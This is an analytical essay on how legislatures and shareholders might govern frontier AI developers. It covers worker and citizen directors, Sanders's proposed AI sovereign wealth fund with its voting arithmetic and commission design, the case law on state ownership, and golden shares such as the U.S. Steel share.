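In 2018, two Democratic senators proposed bills to put worker directors on US company boards, but Congress passed neither. Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would have let employees elect a third of the directors of every listed company. Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have given employees at least 40% of the board seats in companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, listed or not.

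Baldwin's bill would not cover OpenAI because it isn't listed, while Warren's would cover all five developers. Warren's bill would also require these companies to obtain a federal charter and require their directors to consider everyone the business affects. Federal rules on who elects the directors would then override those of Delaware and Texas.

American companies have only one board, so worker directors would help choose the strategy as well as supervise the executives. Legislators would have to decide whose seats the workers get. At Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of the seven directors, employees would get three seats under either bill. If they took the three seats that shareholders now fill, the founders and investors would elect no directors, and if they took even one of the trust's seats, the trust would lose its majority. A larger board would let shareholders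 still elect directors, but the trust would need extra seats to keep its majority.

At some companies, the employees voting for board members would know little about AI. Most SpaceX employees build rockets and satellites, and Google DeepMind's researchers are a small minority of Alphabet's workforce. A statute could reserve a seat for staff who work on models, as German law reserves one for a senior manager.

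### Two chambers, or a council

Ferreras (2025), a sociologist at the University of Louvain, proposes in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* that an AI company have two chambers, one elected by its investors and the other by its workers. The chambers would choose the top managers together, and either could veto a major strategic decision. There would be no casting vote, so a united workforce could block a release even if every investor wanted it.

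The argument for giving workers power on the board is that the people who build the models learn about problems before any regulator does. Ferreras thinks whistleblower protection is inadequate because companies can offset it with generous severance deals that include confidentiality terms. This is a good argument for giving employees a way to reach the board, but it supports a veto only if they would use what they know in the public's interest.

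A double veto also favors whatever the company is already doing, so it makes a risky training run harder to start but also harder to stop. When OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server in July 2026, the cautious choice was to halt the tests, and requiring two majorities to do so would have made things worse. Legislators could fix this by requiring both chambers to approve a release but letting either one order a temporary stop.

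The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* sets out several milder options for AI companies. They could give committees of workers a say in decisions that management now makes, or issue employees shares with extra votes. The biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks gave employees' shares ten votes each in 2021, although its founders count as employees and hold many of those shares. Companies could also create a council of experts and members of the public, with or without binding powers, and give it a board seat. A jury of specialists could score worrying test results when it isn't clear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

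The project, which works on public participation in AI, warns that employees can't always be trusted to act in the public interest when a small elite among them stands to make a great deal of money.

### Would the staff vote for caution?

OpenAI's employees came close to holding a vote in November 2023, when roughly nine in ten of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever signed it days after helping to remove Altman. Under Ferreras's two-chamber model, the workers' chamber would almost certainly have blocked Altman's dismissal.

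Money was part of the reason. Many employees held equity, and investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees like these "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission.

Yet the letter is poor evidence of how staff would vote on a safety question. The directors had named no specific danger, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that wouldn't explain itself. They also signed in front of their colleagues rather than voting by secret ballot. And the alternative was the collapse of the company, whereas a six-week delay would cost an employee with shares very little, especially if it prevented an accident that would hurt the share price. The crisis suggests that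 staff would oppose drastic measures, such as permanently ending a line of research, but it is weak evidence of how they would vote on ordinary delays.

Some employees do want more caution. In 2024, current and former staff from leading AI companies published an open letter, which Ferreras quotes, saying that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. But several signatories had already left, and people who leave lose their vote. Over time, an AI company's electorate will tend to lose its most worried members and gain recruits who are comfortable with its pace.

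A statute could reduce the influence of money by giving each employee one vote regardless of shareholding and by requiring worker directors to sell their shares. It couldn't do much about the shares that other employees hold, which are a large part of their pay. So one or two worker directors with a right to demand reports seem better than a workers' majority. They would give the board information it lacks, and the public's safety wouldn't depend on how the staff voted.

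### Users, data contributors and the public

If employees have mixed motives, a legislature might look for directors in other groups that AI affects. Each group would need a way to choose a director and remove a bad one.

| Group | Who could choose the director | Who could remove the director | What the director would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | The staff, by secret ballot | The staff, by a large majority | Test results and internal disputes, at least in their own team |
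| Users | Verified account holders, or consumer groups | The same voters or groups | How the model behaves in everyday use |
| People whose work trained the model | Associations of writers, artists and programmers | The associations | Disputes over consent and payment |
| The general public | A council of citizens picked by lot | The council | Little at first, more with staff and briefings |

Elections among users have gone badly. In 2012 Facebook asked its users to vote on a plan to end their right to vote on its policies. The result would bind the company only if 30% of users took part. Fewer than 700,000 of about a billion voted, most of them against the plan, and Facebook went ahead. With a lower threshold, a small organized campaign could have decided the vote. An AI developer would also have to keep out fake accounts, which its own products make easier to create. Consumer groups could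 appoint the users' director instead, but users often want the next model as soon as possible, so their representative might well push for faster releases.

People whose work went into the training data are even harder to identify. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, and the settlement required a list of nearly half a million works. A list like that could serve as an electoral roll for authors, but nobody has one for the people who wrote the forum posts and product reviews. The main complaints of people whose work was used are about consent and payment, which copyright law and licensing contracts can settle better than a vote on when to release a model.

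The general public has the strongest interest in preventing a catastrophe but knows the least about how one might happen. The Collective Intelligence Project points to Belgium, where a permanent citizens' council has proved workable and popular. A similar council for an AI company might consist of 50 people chosen by lot who serve for a year or two, hear from experts, and appoint a director with the relevant skills. This would work better than giving the board seat to one of the 50, because few people picked at random could challenge a chief executive about a cyber test. The director would need paid staff independent of the company, because otherwise all briefings would come from the managers whose plans the director is supposed to question.

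American company law would make all these directors hard for their voters to hold to account. The directors would owe their fiduciary duty to the company, not to the people who elected them. They couldn't share a confidential test result with their voters, who wouldn't normally learn how the directors voted either. A legislature could require the company to publish each director's vote on a release a few months later, because voters would otherwise have no basis for removing a director.

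### Directors with a mission the owners dislike

Critics of mission-minded directors usually expect them to give in to investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that these directors may also go too far in pursuing the mission. The paper examines "guardians", people not chosen by investors who can overrule them for the sake of a mission. It identifies only three companies that have had both such guardians and investors who might strongly disagree with them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

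At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors held nine of the 11 board seats. They had authority over the company's social mission and brand, while its parent, Unilever, ran the business and picked the chief executive. For two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. By the directors' account, they talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute led to lawsuits in two countries. Fried and Reiter estimate that it cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors'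 wishes. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, and the removed directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. When an executive objected that the directors couldn't let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." The directors nearly wiped out the investors. Altman stayed, and Sutskever and other researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left, so OpenAI may have become less safe.

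The Ben & Jerry's case is convincing, but the OpenAI case is less so. The independent review did not attribute Altman's dismissal to a dispute about safety, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed under another chief executive. Three companies are also a small sample, and the two decades of quiet compromise at Ben & Jerry's are some evidence against the argument. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

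The paper's explanation of why guardians fail is more useful than its count of failures. Nobody can pay a director according to how much humanity has benefited, and at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI nobody outside the board could easily remove a director. Fried and Reiter therefore favor the failsafe that Anthropic gave its stockholders, though they accept that it makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

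Elections are another way to hold guardians accountable. Directors chosen by the staff or by a citizens' council would answer to those voters rather than to the investors, and the voters could replace a director who pursued a private cause. A minority of such directors also couldn't dismiss the chief executive on their own, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. On a board of 12, four of them would have to persuade three shareholder directors, which would mean explaining their reasons, as OpenAI's directors never did.

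Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do the public much good, because competitors will take up whatever profitable projects the guardians turn down. They don't expect many companies to adopt such guardians voluntarily. Both points favor a statute over the private arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress put worker or citizen directors on the boards of all five American developers, a board that voted for a delay would have less reason to fear that its rivals would overtake it in the meantime, although the rule would not cover Chinese developers.

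## Public voting shares and state-appointed directors

A government could also become a large shareholder and elect directors as other shareholders do. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced on June 18, 2026, would create a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns, and give it half of every large American AI company. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, the fund's managers would use their votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control, and it will expire with the present Congress. But it specifies how the state could gain votes and board seats, and those details affect how much control the state would get.

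### How 100 shares become 200

The bill applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $200 million a year from its AI business. This covers developers and sellers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, owners of AI data centers, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and makers of advanced robots. The wide scope does more to raise money than to control dangerous AI, since a robot maker, for example, has no say over when OpenAI releases a model.

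Each company would pay a tax in stock by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class, even if the company's charter forbade this. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Founders who had 50.1% of the votes would keep their shares, but their share of the votes would fall to 25.05%.

The same arithmetic applies to companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes, because the Treasury would get half of those shares too. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at 61%. In a separate AI company with the same share structure, his share would fall to 30.5%.

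The bill would also require a company to give the fund a matching share whenever it later issued one, including to its own employees, although Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax. The penalty for underpaying would entitle the Treasury to 60% of the company, giving the state a majority. To reach that stake, the company would have to issue 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

### What half of the votes can do

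Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so the fund's influence would depend on how many directors it could elect. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill goes further and requires the fund to elect as many directors as its shares allow.

At most listed companies, a fund with half the votes could elect every director. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, and many private shareholders never vote. If holders of 80% of the private shares voted against the fund, it would still win every seat, with 50% of all possible votes to their 40%. The vote would tie only if every private shareholder voted against it. The existing directors would then stay, and a Delaware court could appoint a custodian to break the deadlock.

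Mergers and changes to the charter need a majority of all shares, whether or not their holders vote. The fund could block these decisions by itself but couldn't pass them without at least one private share. A share buyback, which is routine at large companies, could accidentally give the state a majority. If a company had 200 shares and bought back one from a private investor, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 199.

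A fund that elected the whole board could replace the chief executive or require the board's approval for every release. The state would then control the company, although Sanders described something closer to a partnership. If Congress wanted a partnership, it could let the fund elect only half of the directors and set a rule for breaking ties.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's special shares

The result is different at Anthropic because the bill gives the fund half of each class of stock, including classes with no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' Class F stock as a whole carries 50.1% of the general vote. If Anthropic had to issue a second Class F share, the founders and the fund would presumably split that 50.1% equally.

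| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class F share | 50.1% of the general vote | 25.05% |
| Private holders of Class A | 49.9% | 24.95% |
| Public fund | None | 50% |
| Choice of four directors through Class T | The trust | The trust and the fund, with one share each |

Some Class A holders would probably not vote, so the fund could win all three seats that the general vote fills, including the ones Dario and Daniela Amodei hold. For the other four seats, the trust and the fund would hold one Class T share each, so they could elect or remove a director only if they agreed. The trust's present appointees would stay until the two agreed to replace them.

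The founders would therefore lose their power over board elections almost at once, while the trust would keep a veto. Mowshowitz thinks founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. The fund might be able to stop them, because it would also get half of the employees' Class E votes. Sanders probably didn't plan this, since Anthropic filed its prospectus four months after he introduced the bill.

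The fund would also get half of the special shares that the OpenAI Foundation uses to appoint the operating company's directors. The Foundation would then need the fund's agreement to appoint any director, although two attorneys general had worked to keep the Foundation in control.

Porcaro suggests that a government might try to seize only Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares, for far less than the company's market value, though courts might well reject this. Holding all of both classes would let the government choose the entire board, whereas the bill would give it only half of each class.

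### The commission that would cast the votes

The bill would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury to manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists drawn up by leaders of Congress.

| Commissioner | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
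| Representative of labor | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in managing public funds | Speaker of the House |
| Expert in AI | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. But if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write every list, and the other party would have only a right to be consulted on five of them. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, which the bill doesn't stagger, so a single president might replace all seven within a few months.

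Commissioners couldn't own AI stock, and couldn't work for an AI company for two years before their appointment or five years after leaving. These rules sensibly guard against favoritism, but they make it hard to find commissioners who understand frontier models. The commission's staff would earn less than $200,000 a year, a fraction of what AI companies pay researchers.

The commission would appoint directors to each company's board, and these directors would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would also change the directors' legal duties so that pursuing these goals always counted as a proper purpose, even against the company's financial interests. Nobody could sue over a board decision on the grounds that it advanced them.

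This would spare the fund's directors the conflict of duties that worker and citizen directors face. But the protection is very broad. A director who delayed a model because it had failed a cyber test would have the same immunity as one who delayed a safe model because it might replace call-center workers. The bill doesn't rank the five goals, so a director could legally justify almost any vote.

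### Published votes and a ban on coordination

The commission would have to publish, at least quarterly, how it voted its shares. That would show which directors it elected, but not what they did about a particular model. A yearly report is meant to fill this gap by describing the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board". But another clause bars commissioners from serving on company boards, and the directors they choose aren't commissioners, so on a literal reading the report would have no positions to describe. Congress could easily fix this by applying the reporting rule to the chosen directors.

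The ban on coordination is a bigger problem for safety. The commission could not use its votes at competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The ban exists because an owner of half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would earn more if both raised their prices.

But a shared owner could also coordinate a delay across companies, which no single board can do. Suppose that tests at all five developers revealed the same dangerous capability, and each board was willing to wait six weeks only if the others did. A commission with half of the votes at every company could arrange the delay. The ban would probably forbid this, because release dates are part of how the companies compete. The commission might still apply one safety standard to each company separately, but lawyers would argue over whether that had a coordinating effect.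 An exception for safety measures that the commission announced publicly would permit a common pause and keep the ban on price-fixing.

### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. The Supreme Court upheld them in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), ruling that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a commissioner just for disagreeing with him.

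The Court has since retreated from that decision. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it described *Humphrey's Executor* as an exception for multi-member expert bodies that don't exercise substantial executive power. In May 2025 it let President Trump's dismissals of members of two federal labor boards take effect while their lawsuits continued, reasoning that the boards probably do exercise such power. In September 2025 it did the same with his dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

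The AI commission would be vulnerable even under the narrow version of the exception in *Seila Law*. It would sit inside the Treasury, manage trillions of dollars of government property and choose the directors of the country's most important companies, and those powers are hard to describe as anything but executive. The commission's best defense might be the Court's 2025 remark that the Federal Reserve is a special case, a quasi-private body in the tradition of the early national banks. The government owned shares in those banks, but the banks, unlike the commission, did not own half of an industry.

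If a court struck down the protection, it would probably leave the rest of the law in place, as the Supreme Court did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law*. The commission would keep its votes, but the president could dismiss commissioners over how they cast them. The rules on party balance and expertise would then do little to keep the White House from directing the boards of all five developers. Congress should therefore decide how many votes to give the commission on the assumption that the president will control them.

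### Ninety days to break up Google

The bill would also make every covered company separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days. Google would have to split its AI models from its search engine, Meta its models from its social networks, and SpaceX its models from its rockets. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation. After the split, the tax would fall only on the AI company, but it would be due even if the split wasn't finished by the deadline.

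Separating the AI business from its parent company would make the fund's votes more useful, because the directors would deal with models all the time. A state-chosen director at Alphabet would spend most meetings on advertising and phones. But a rushed split could itself cause an accident, because the people who test models and guard their weights would be changing employers and computer systems at the same time. AT&T had two years to carry out its breakup after agreeing to it in January 1982, and its local telephone companies were already fairly distinct, but Google's AI is built into its search engine, and the two share engineers and data centers.

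The rule also affects companies that do little besides AI. An AI company couldn't share a director or officer with any organization outside the industry. This would end the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company, which would be an improvement. It would also exclude most experienced outside directors, who usually have jobs elsewhere. The bill forbids other businesses from "holding" an AI company. If that includes minority stakes, Microsoft would have to sell its shares in OpenAI, and Amazon its shares in Anthropic.

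### Sharing the money without sharing control

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of public ownership spread the gains from AI and which strengthen oversight. Sanders's bill is meant to do both. A government can also do either one alone, because a company can separate rights to profits from voting rights, as Anthropic does with its Class N and Class F shares.

Alaska's fund pays residents without giving the state control over an industry. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and sends out a yearly check, which was $1,000 in 2025 according to the bill's findings. Sanders's fund could pay out 5% of its market value each year, or $350 billion if it were worth $7 trillion. That is a little over $1,000 per American, in line with the estimate in Columbia Gorge News.

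The companies have proposed much smaller stakes. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake. Ya Libnan's *OpenAI proposes handing 5% stake to the Trump administration* (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's price in its March funding round. Under the payout rule in Sanders's bill, it would pay each American about $6 a year. The stake would give the government little influence as long as the Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors.

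Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Anthropic was staying out of the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had published no details by July. Anthropic has since set up a private version. It placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund, Lichtenberg reports. The shares were worth around $60 billion at the price expected before the listing.

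The clearest recent American example of a passive stake is the 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel that the government took in August 2025. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) shows that the government gave up influence to get the shares, by paying out planned subsidies early and releasing Intel from many of its obligations under a grant meant to get new factories built. An AI company could offer stock in return for similar leniency on safety.

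Governments have several ways of limiting the votes that come with their shares:

| Holder | Size of stake | How it votes |
|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel, since 2025 | 9.9% | With Intel's board, with some exceptions |
| US Treasury in Citigroup, 2009 | About a third | Freely on directors and major deals, otherwise in the same proportions as other shareholders |
| Norway's oil fund | At most 10% of a company's votes | Freely, announcing its votes five days before a meeting |
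| US federal employees' retirement fund | Small stakes in thousands of companies | The law bars officials from voting, so private fund managers do it |
| Sanders's AI fund | 50% | Freely, electing as many directors as possible |

The retirement fund's rule suits a government that wants only the money, because it prevents any president from telling the fund how to vote. The Citigroup rule still lets the state choose directors, so a president could use an AI fund to take over a board. A cap on voting power like Norway's would be better for a government that wants some influence. With 10% of the votes, a fund could publicly oppose a reckless director but would need other shareholders' support to remove one. Sanders's fund could have a large claim on profits but limited power if most of its shares were nonvoting.

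### How companies with state owners perform

Many studies find that private companies are more profitable and efficient than comparable state-owned ones, and William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reached the same conclusion in a 2001 survey of privatization research. But governments often own companies for reasons other than profit, so these findings are weaker evidence against state ownership than they seem. An AI company that delayed a risky model would also look less efficient in such a study.

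Mixed state and private ownership may make a company less profitable. In a 1989 study of the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States, Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining found that companies with mixed ownership did no better than fully state-owned ones and were often less profitable, perhaps because managers had to satisfy owners who wanted different things. But Nandini Gupta found in 2005 that selling even a minority of shares in Indian state companies to private investors improved the companies' profits and productivity. The state kept clear control of those companies, so Boardman and Vining's result is more worrying for an AI company split exactly in half, although they couldn't rule out that governments had invested in weaker companies to begin with.

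Board seats seem to matter too. In 2015, Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and Megginson found that listed companies' share prices rose on news that a sovereign wealth fund had bought shares, but less than when private investors bought similar stakes. The companies' profitability and sales growth fell over the next three years. These effects were stronger when the fund took a board seat.

The best American evidence is more reassuring. During the Second World War, the US government seized enemy-owned shares in companies operating in the United States and held some for up to 23 years. A 1997 study by Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin found that 17 of these companies performed about as well as their private-sector competitors. However, the government regarded itself as a temporary custodian and wasn't trying to promote worker welfare or slow down a technology. The study is therefore better evidence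 for passive state ownership than for Sanders's plan.

Profits are a poor measure of whether state owners make companies safer. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro examined this more directly in 2016, comparing government-owned and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The government-owned ones broke environmental and drinking-water rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. Many of the government-owned ones were local bodies with tight budgets, unlike OpenAI. Still, the finding suggests that government ownership of a company can weaken regulation of it.

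Volkswagen had state-appointed directors as well as worker directors during its emissions cheating. The German state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the votes, has two seats on the supervisory board. Stephan Weil, the state's premier, held one of them when the scandal broke in 2015. There is no evidence that he knew of the cheating beforehand. But that October, although he was supposed to represent the public, his office sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the scandal to check before he gave it to the state parliament.

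### When the regulator owns the company

Critics of the bill expect the same kind of conflict in AI. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points out that even OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake raised questions about regulatory conflicts. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may find a government stake attractive partly as insurance against regulation.

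One reply is that the government already profits from these companies through taxes. At the federal rate of 21%, it collects 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would add a claim to about 4 of the remaining 79 cents, which hardly changes its incentives. A 50% stake would add 39.5 cents, bringing the government's total to about 60 cents. The conflict is therefore much more serious under Sanders's bill than under OpenAI's proposal.

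Yearly checks would also give voters a financial reason to oppose safety rules. If a rule cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the payment to each American would fall by about $100. Voters would complain to members of Congress about the smaller check, but would be less likely to notice an accident that the rule had prevented. The fund would also need cash to pay for the checks. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, as Mowshowitz notes, so the commission would have to sell shares, which the bill tries to avoid, or press companies to pay out profits. That pressure would give companies another reason to release their next models early.

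The bill forbids the fund from using its money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. A better protection would be to give safety regulation to an agency that receives no money from the fund and does not help manage it. Nonvoting shares would also help, because the commission could not use its directors to put the fund's income first.

### Would investors still pay for new models?

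The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, expects it to slow innovation. Analysts quoted by Columbia Gorge News predicted that American companies would fall behind their competitors and move abroad.

The first transfer would halve the value of every existing share, which would anger investors but wouldn't by itself make a new data center less profitable. The later matching shares could do more damage. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells $20 billion of new stock at a fair price. It must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $100 billion to $110 billion. The new investors hold $20 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $90 billion. They have lost $10 billion, half of what the company raised.

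Owners who faced such a loss would borrow more and issue less stock, and would develop fewer models if they couldn't borrow enough. This would be a poor way to slow the growth of AI, even for people who want that, because the cost would fall just as heavily on a company raising money for safety research. Congress could remove the problem by dropping the matching rule and letting the fund's share shrink as companies raised new capital, as any other shareholder's does.

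Moving abroad to avoid the tax would be harder than the critics suggest. A foreign company that took over an American AI developer would still count as American for tax purposes if the developer's old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did significant business there. New companies could start elsewhere, though, and a growing American company would have a strong reason to stay below $200 million in revenue, because one dollar more could make it owe half of its stock.

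In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Giving the public a say in a technology that could endanger it may be worth some loss of investment. But the argument works only if the public gets that say, and a commission whose members the president could dismiss might give it to the White House instead.

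### Political control of what models say

A government that chose an AI company's directors could influence much more than safety. Hundreds of millions of people ask AI models about elections, wars and public figures. A president who disliked a model's answers could press the commission to replace the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Political balance isn't among the bill's five goals, but the bill doesn't forbid directors from interfering with a model's answers.

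Supporters can point out that private owners already have this power. Musk can change how xAI's models discuss politics without asking anyone, and he doesn't have to publish a voting record. But competition limits the damage, because users who distrust one company's model can switch to another's. A fund that chose the boards of all five developers would weaken that protection. The ban on coordination covers only competitive conduct, so it wouldn't prevent pressure on every company to give the same political answers.

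Congress could forbid the commission and its directors from giving instructions about a model's political content, and let the company's employees report violations to a court. This would deter written orders more than informal pressure, such as a director mentioning over lunch that the White House is unhappy.

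## Golden shares and other state vetoes

A golden share can give the state a veto over selected company decisions for a dollar or for nothing, whereas Sanders's bill would take half of a company's stock to give the state a say in running it. The company's charter creates a special class of stock for the government and lists what the company may not do without the government's written consent. If selling the company is on the list, the government can block a sale even if every other shareholder wants it.

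A contract could contain the same list, but if the company breaks it, the act usually stands and the state has to sue. A charter can make the forbidden act void, as though it had never happened. This works well for a merger, which exists only because the law recognizes it, but badly for publishing an AI model's weights, because no court can retrieve all the copies.

### The U.S. Steel share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies signed a security agreement with the government. U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that the agreement includes about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a golden share. *Nippon Steel completes US$15bn takeover of US Steel* (Youd, 2025) reports that the share pays the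 government no dividends and doesn't oblige it to invest.

The charter that U.S. Steel filed that month, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces, lists the decisions that need consent:

| Decision | Consent needed until |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | June 18, 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 18, 2035 |
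| Reducing or delaying the promised investments | No end date |
| Changing the company's name, leaving Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Making a material purchase of an American competitor | No end date |
| Selling steel for less than 85% of a market benchmark, averaged over six months | No end date |
| Taking direct aid from the Japanese government, with exceptions | No end date |
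| Changing where it gets its steel and raw materials, with exceptions | No end date |
| Departing from the government's recommendations on trade actions | No end date |
| Amending the charter | No end date |

The companies' summary also lists a veto on moving production or jobs out of the country. Some of these items have little to do with national security. A price floor, for instance, mainly protects rival steelmakers.

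The charter gives the veto to Donald J. Trump by name, or to someone he designates, for as long as he is president. Under any other president, it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belongs to whoever is president, which contradicts the charter's wording.

The government can also appoint and remove one director, whom the companies describe as independent. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary there. Unless Trump decides otherwise, both men keep these roles for as long as they work for the government. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is hardly independent of the White House, since he works for the government and Trump can replace him.

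The one reported use of the share came within three months. U.S. Steel had told workers at Granite City that the plant would close in November 2025, although they would still be paid. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that the administration wouldn't allow it, and on September 19 the company reversed its decision, according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). The charter makes an exception for temporary idling, so the company might have had grounds to resist. A warning like Lutnick's is quicker than a formal refusal and leaves no written decision for a court to review.

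The share has affected decisions its terms don't cover. Labor experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) thought the share would strengthen the steelworkers' union in that year's contract talks, because the company could no longer easily threaten to move jobs abroad. They also expected the talks to be slower and the company to be more hesitant about wages, since it would need the government's consent to change its plans if business turned bad. The share doesn't stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover.

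### Could Washington ask an AI company for one?

The legal basis for the U.S. Steel share would be hard to apply to AI safety. Harrell explains that the law on foreign investment lets the government impose conditions on a foreign takeover to reduce national security risks, and that its wording doesn't rule out a golden share. But the risk has to result from the takeover. If Anthropic trains a model in the United States that can help someone build a weapon, that risk doesn't result from a foreign takeover.

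The lawyers Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) warn in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that the committee reviewing foreign investments could now demand a golden share without the president's involvement, which they say would let it "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. That overstates what a veto can do, but AI developers raise money from abroad, including from Gulf state funds, and some of those investments could give the committee a chance to demand a golden share.

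A company could also offer a golden share in return for something else it wanted from the government. Harrell notes that a company that has agreed to such a deal is unlikely to challenge it, and that others would face procedural hurdles if they sued. Such a deal would no longer be unusual. *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* (Schatz 2026) reports that the administration has built up nearly $30 billion of stakes and similar arrangements in American companies. But Congress would have to pass a law to impose golden shares on all five developers, which would raise constitutional questions about property.

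### What European judges allow

Britain invented golden shares in the 1980s, when it was selling state companies and wanted to keep foreign buyers from taking them over. The government typically kept one special share with a face value of £1. Its share in Jaguar was meant to stop anyone from owning more than 15% of the carmaker until the end of 1990, but the government gave up the protection early, in 1989, when Ford wanted to buy the company. The government still has a golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems, which it uses to preserve a 15% limit on any single foreign holding and a rule that the chief executive must be British.

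European Union law limits golden shares because they can discourage investors from other member states, and the EU treaties protect the free movement of capital. Under the Court of Justice's test, a state may keep a golden share only if it serves a public interest such as security of supply, doesn't discriminate by nationality and goes no further than necessary. If investors or the company need the state's permission, the grounds for refusal must be precise and known in advance, and those affected must be able to challenge a refusal in court.

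The Court applied this test to France and Belgium on the same day in June 2002. France had kept a share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and the minister could block the sale of certain subsidiaries. The Court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in its oil supply during a crisis, but ruled against it because the rules set no criteria for when the minister could refuse investors, which left the minister almost unlimited discretion.

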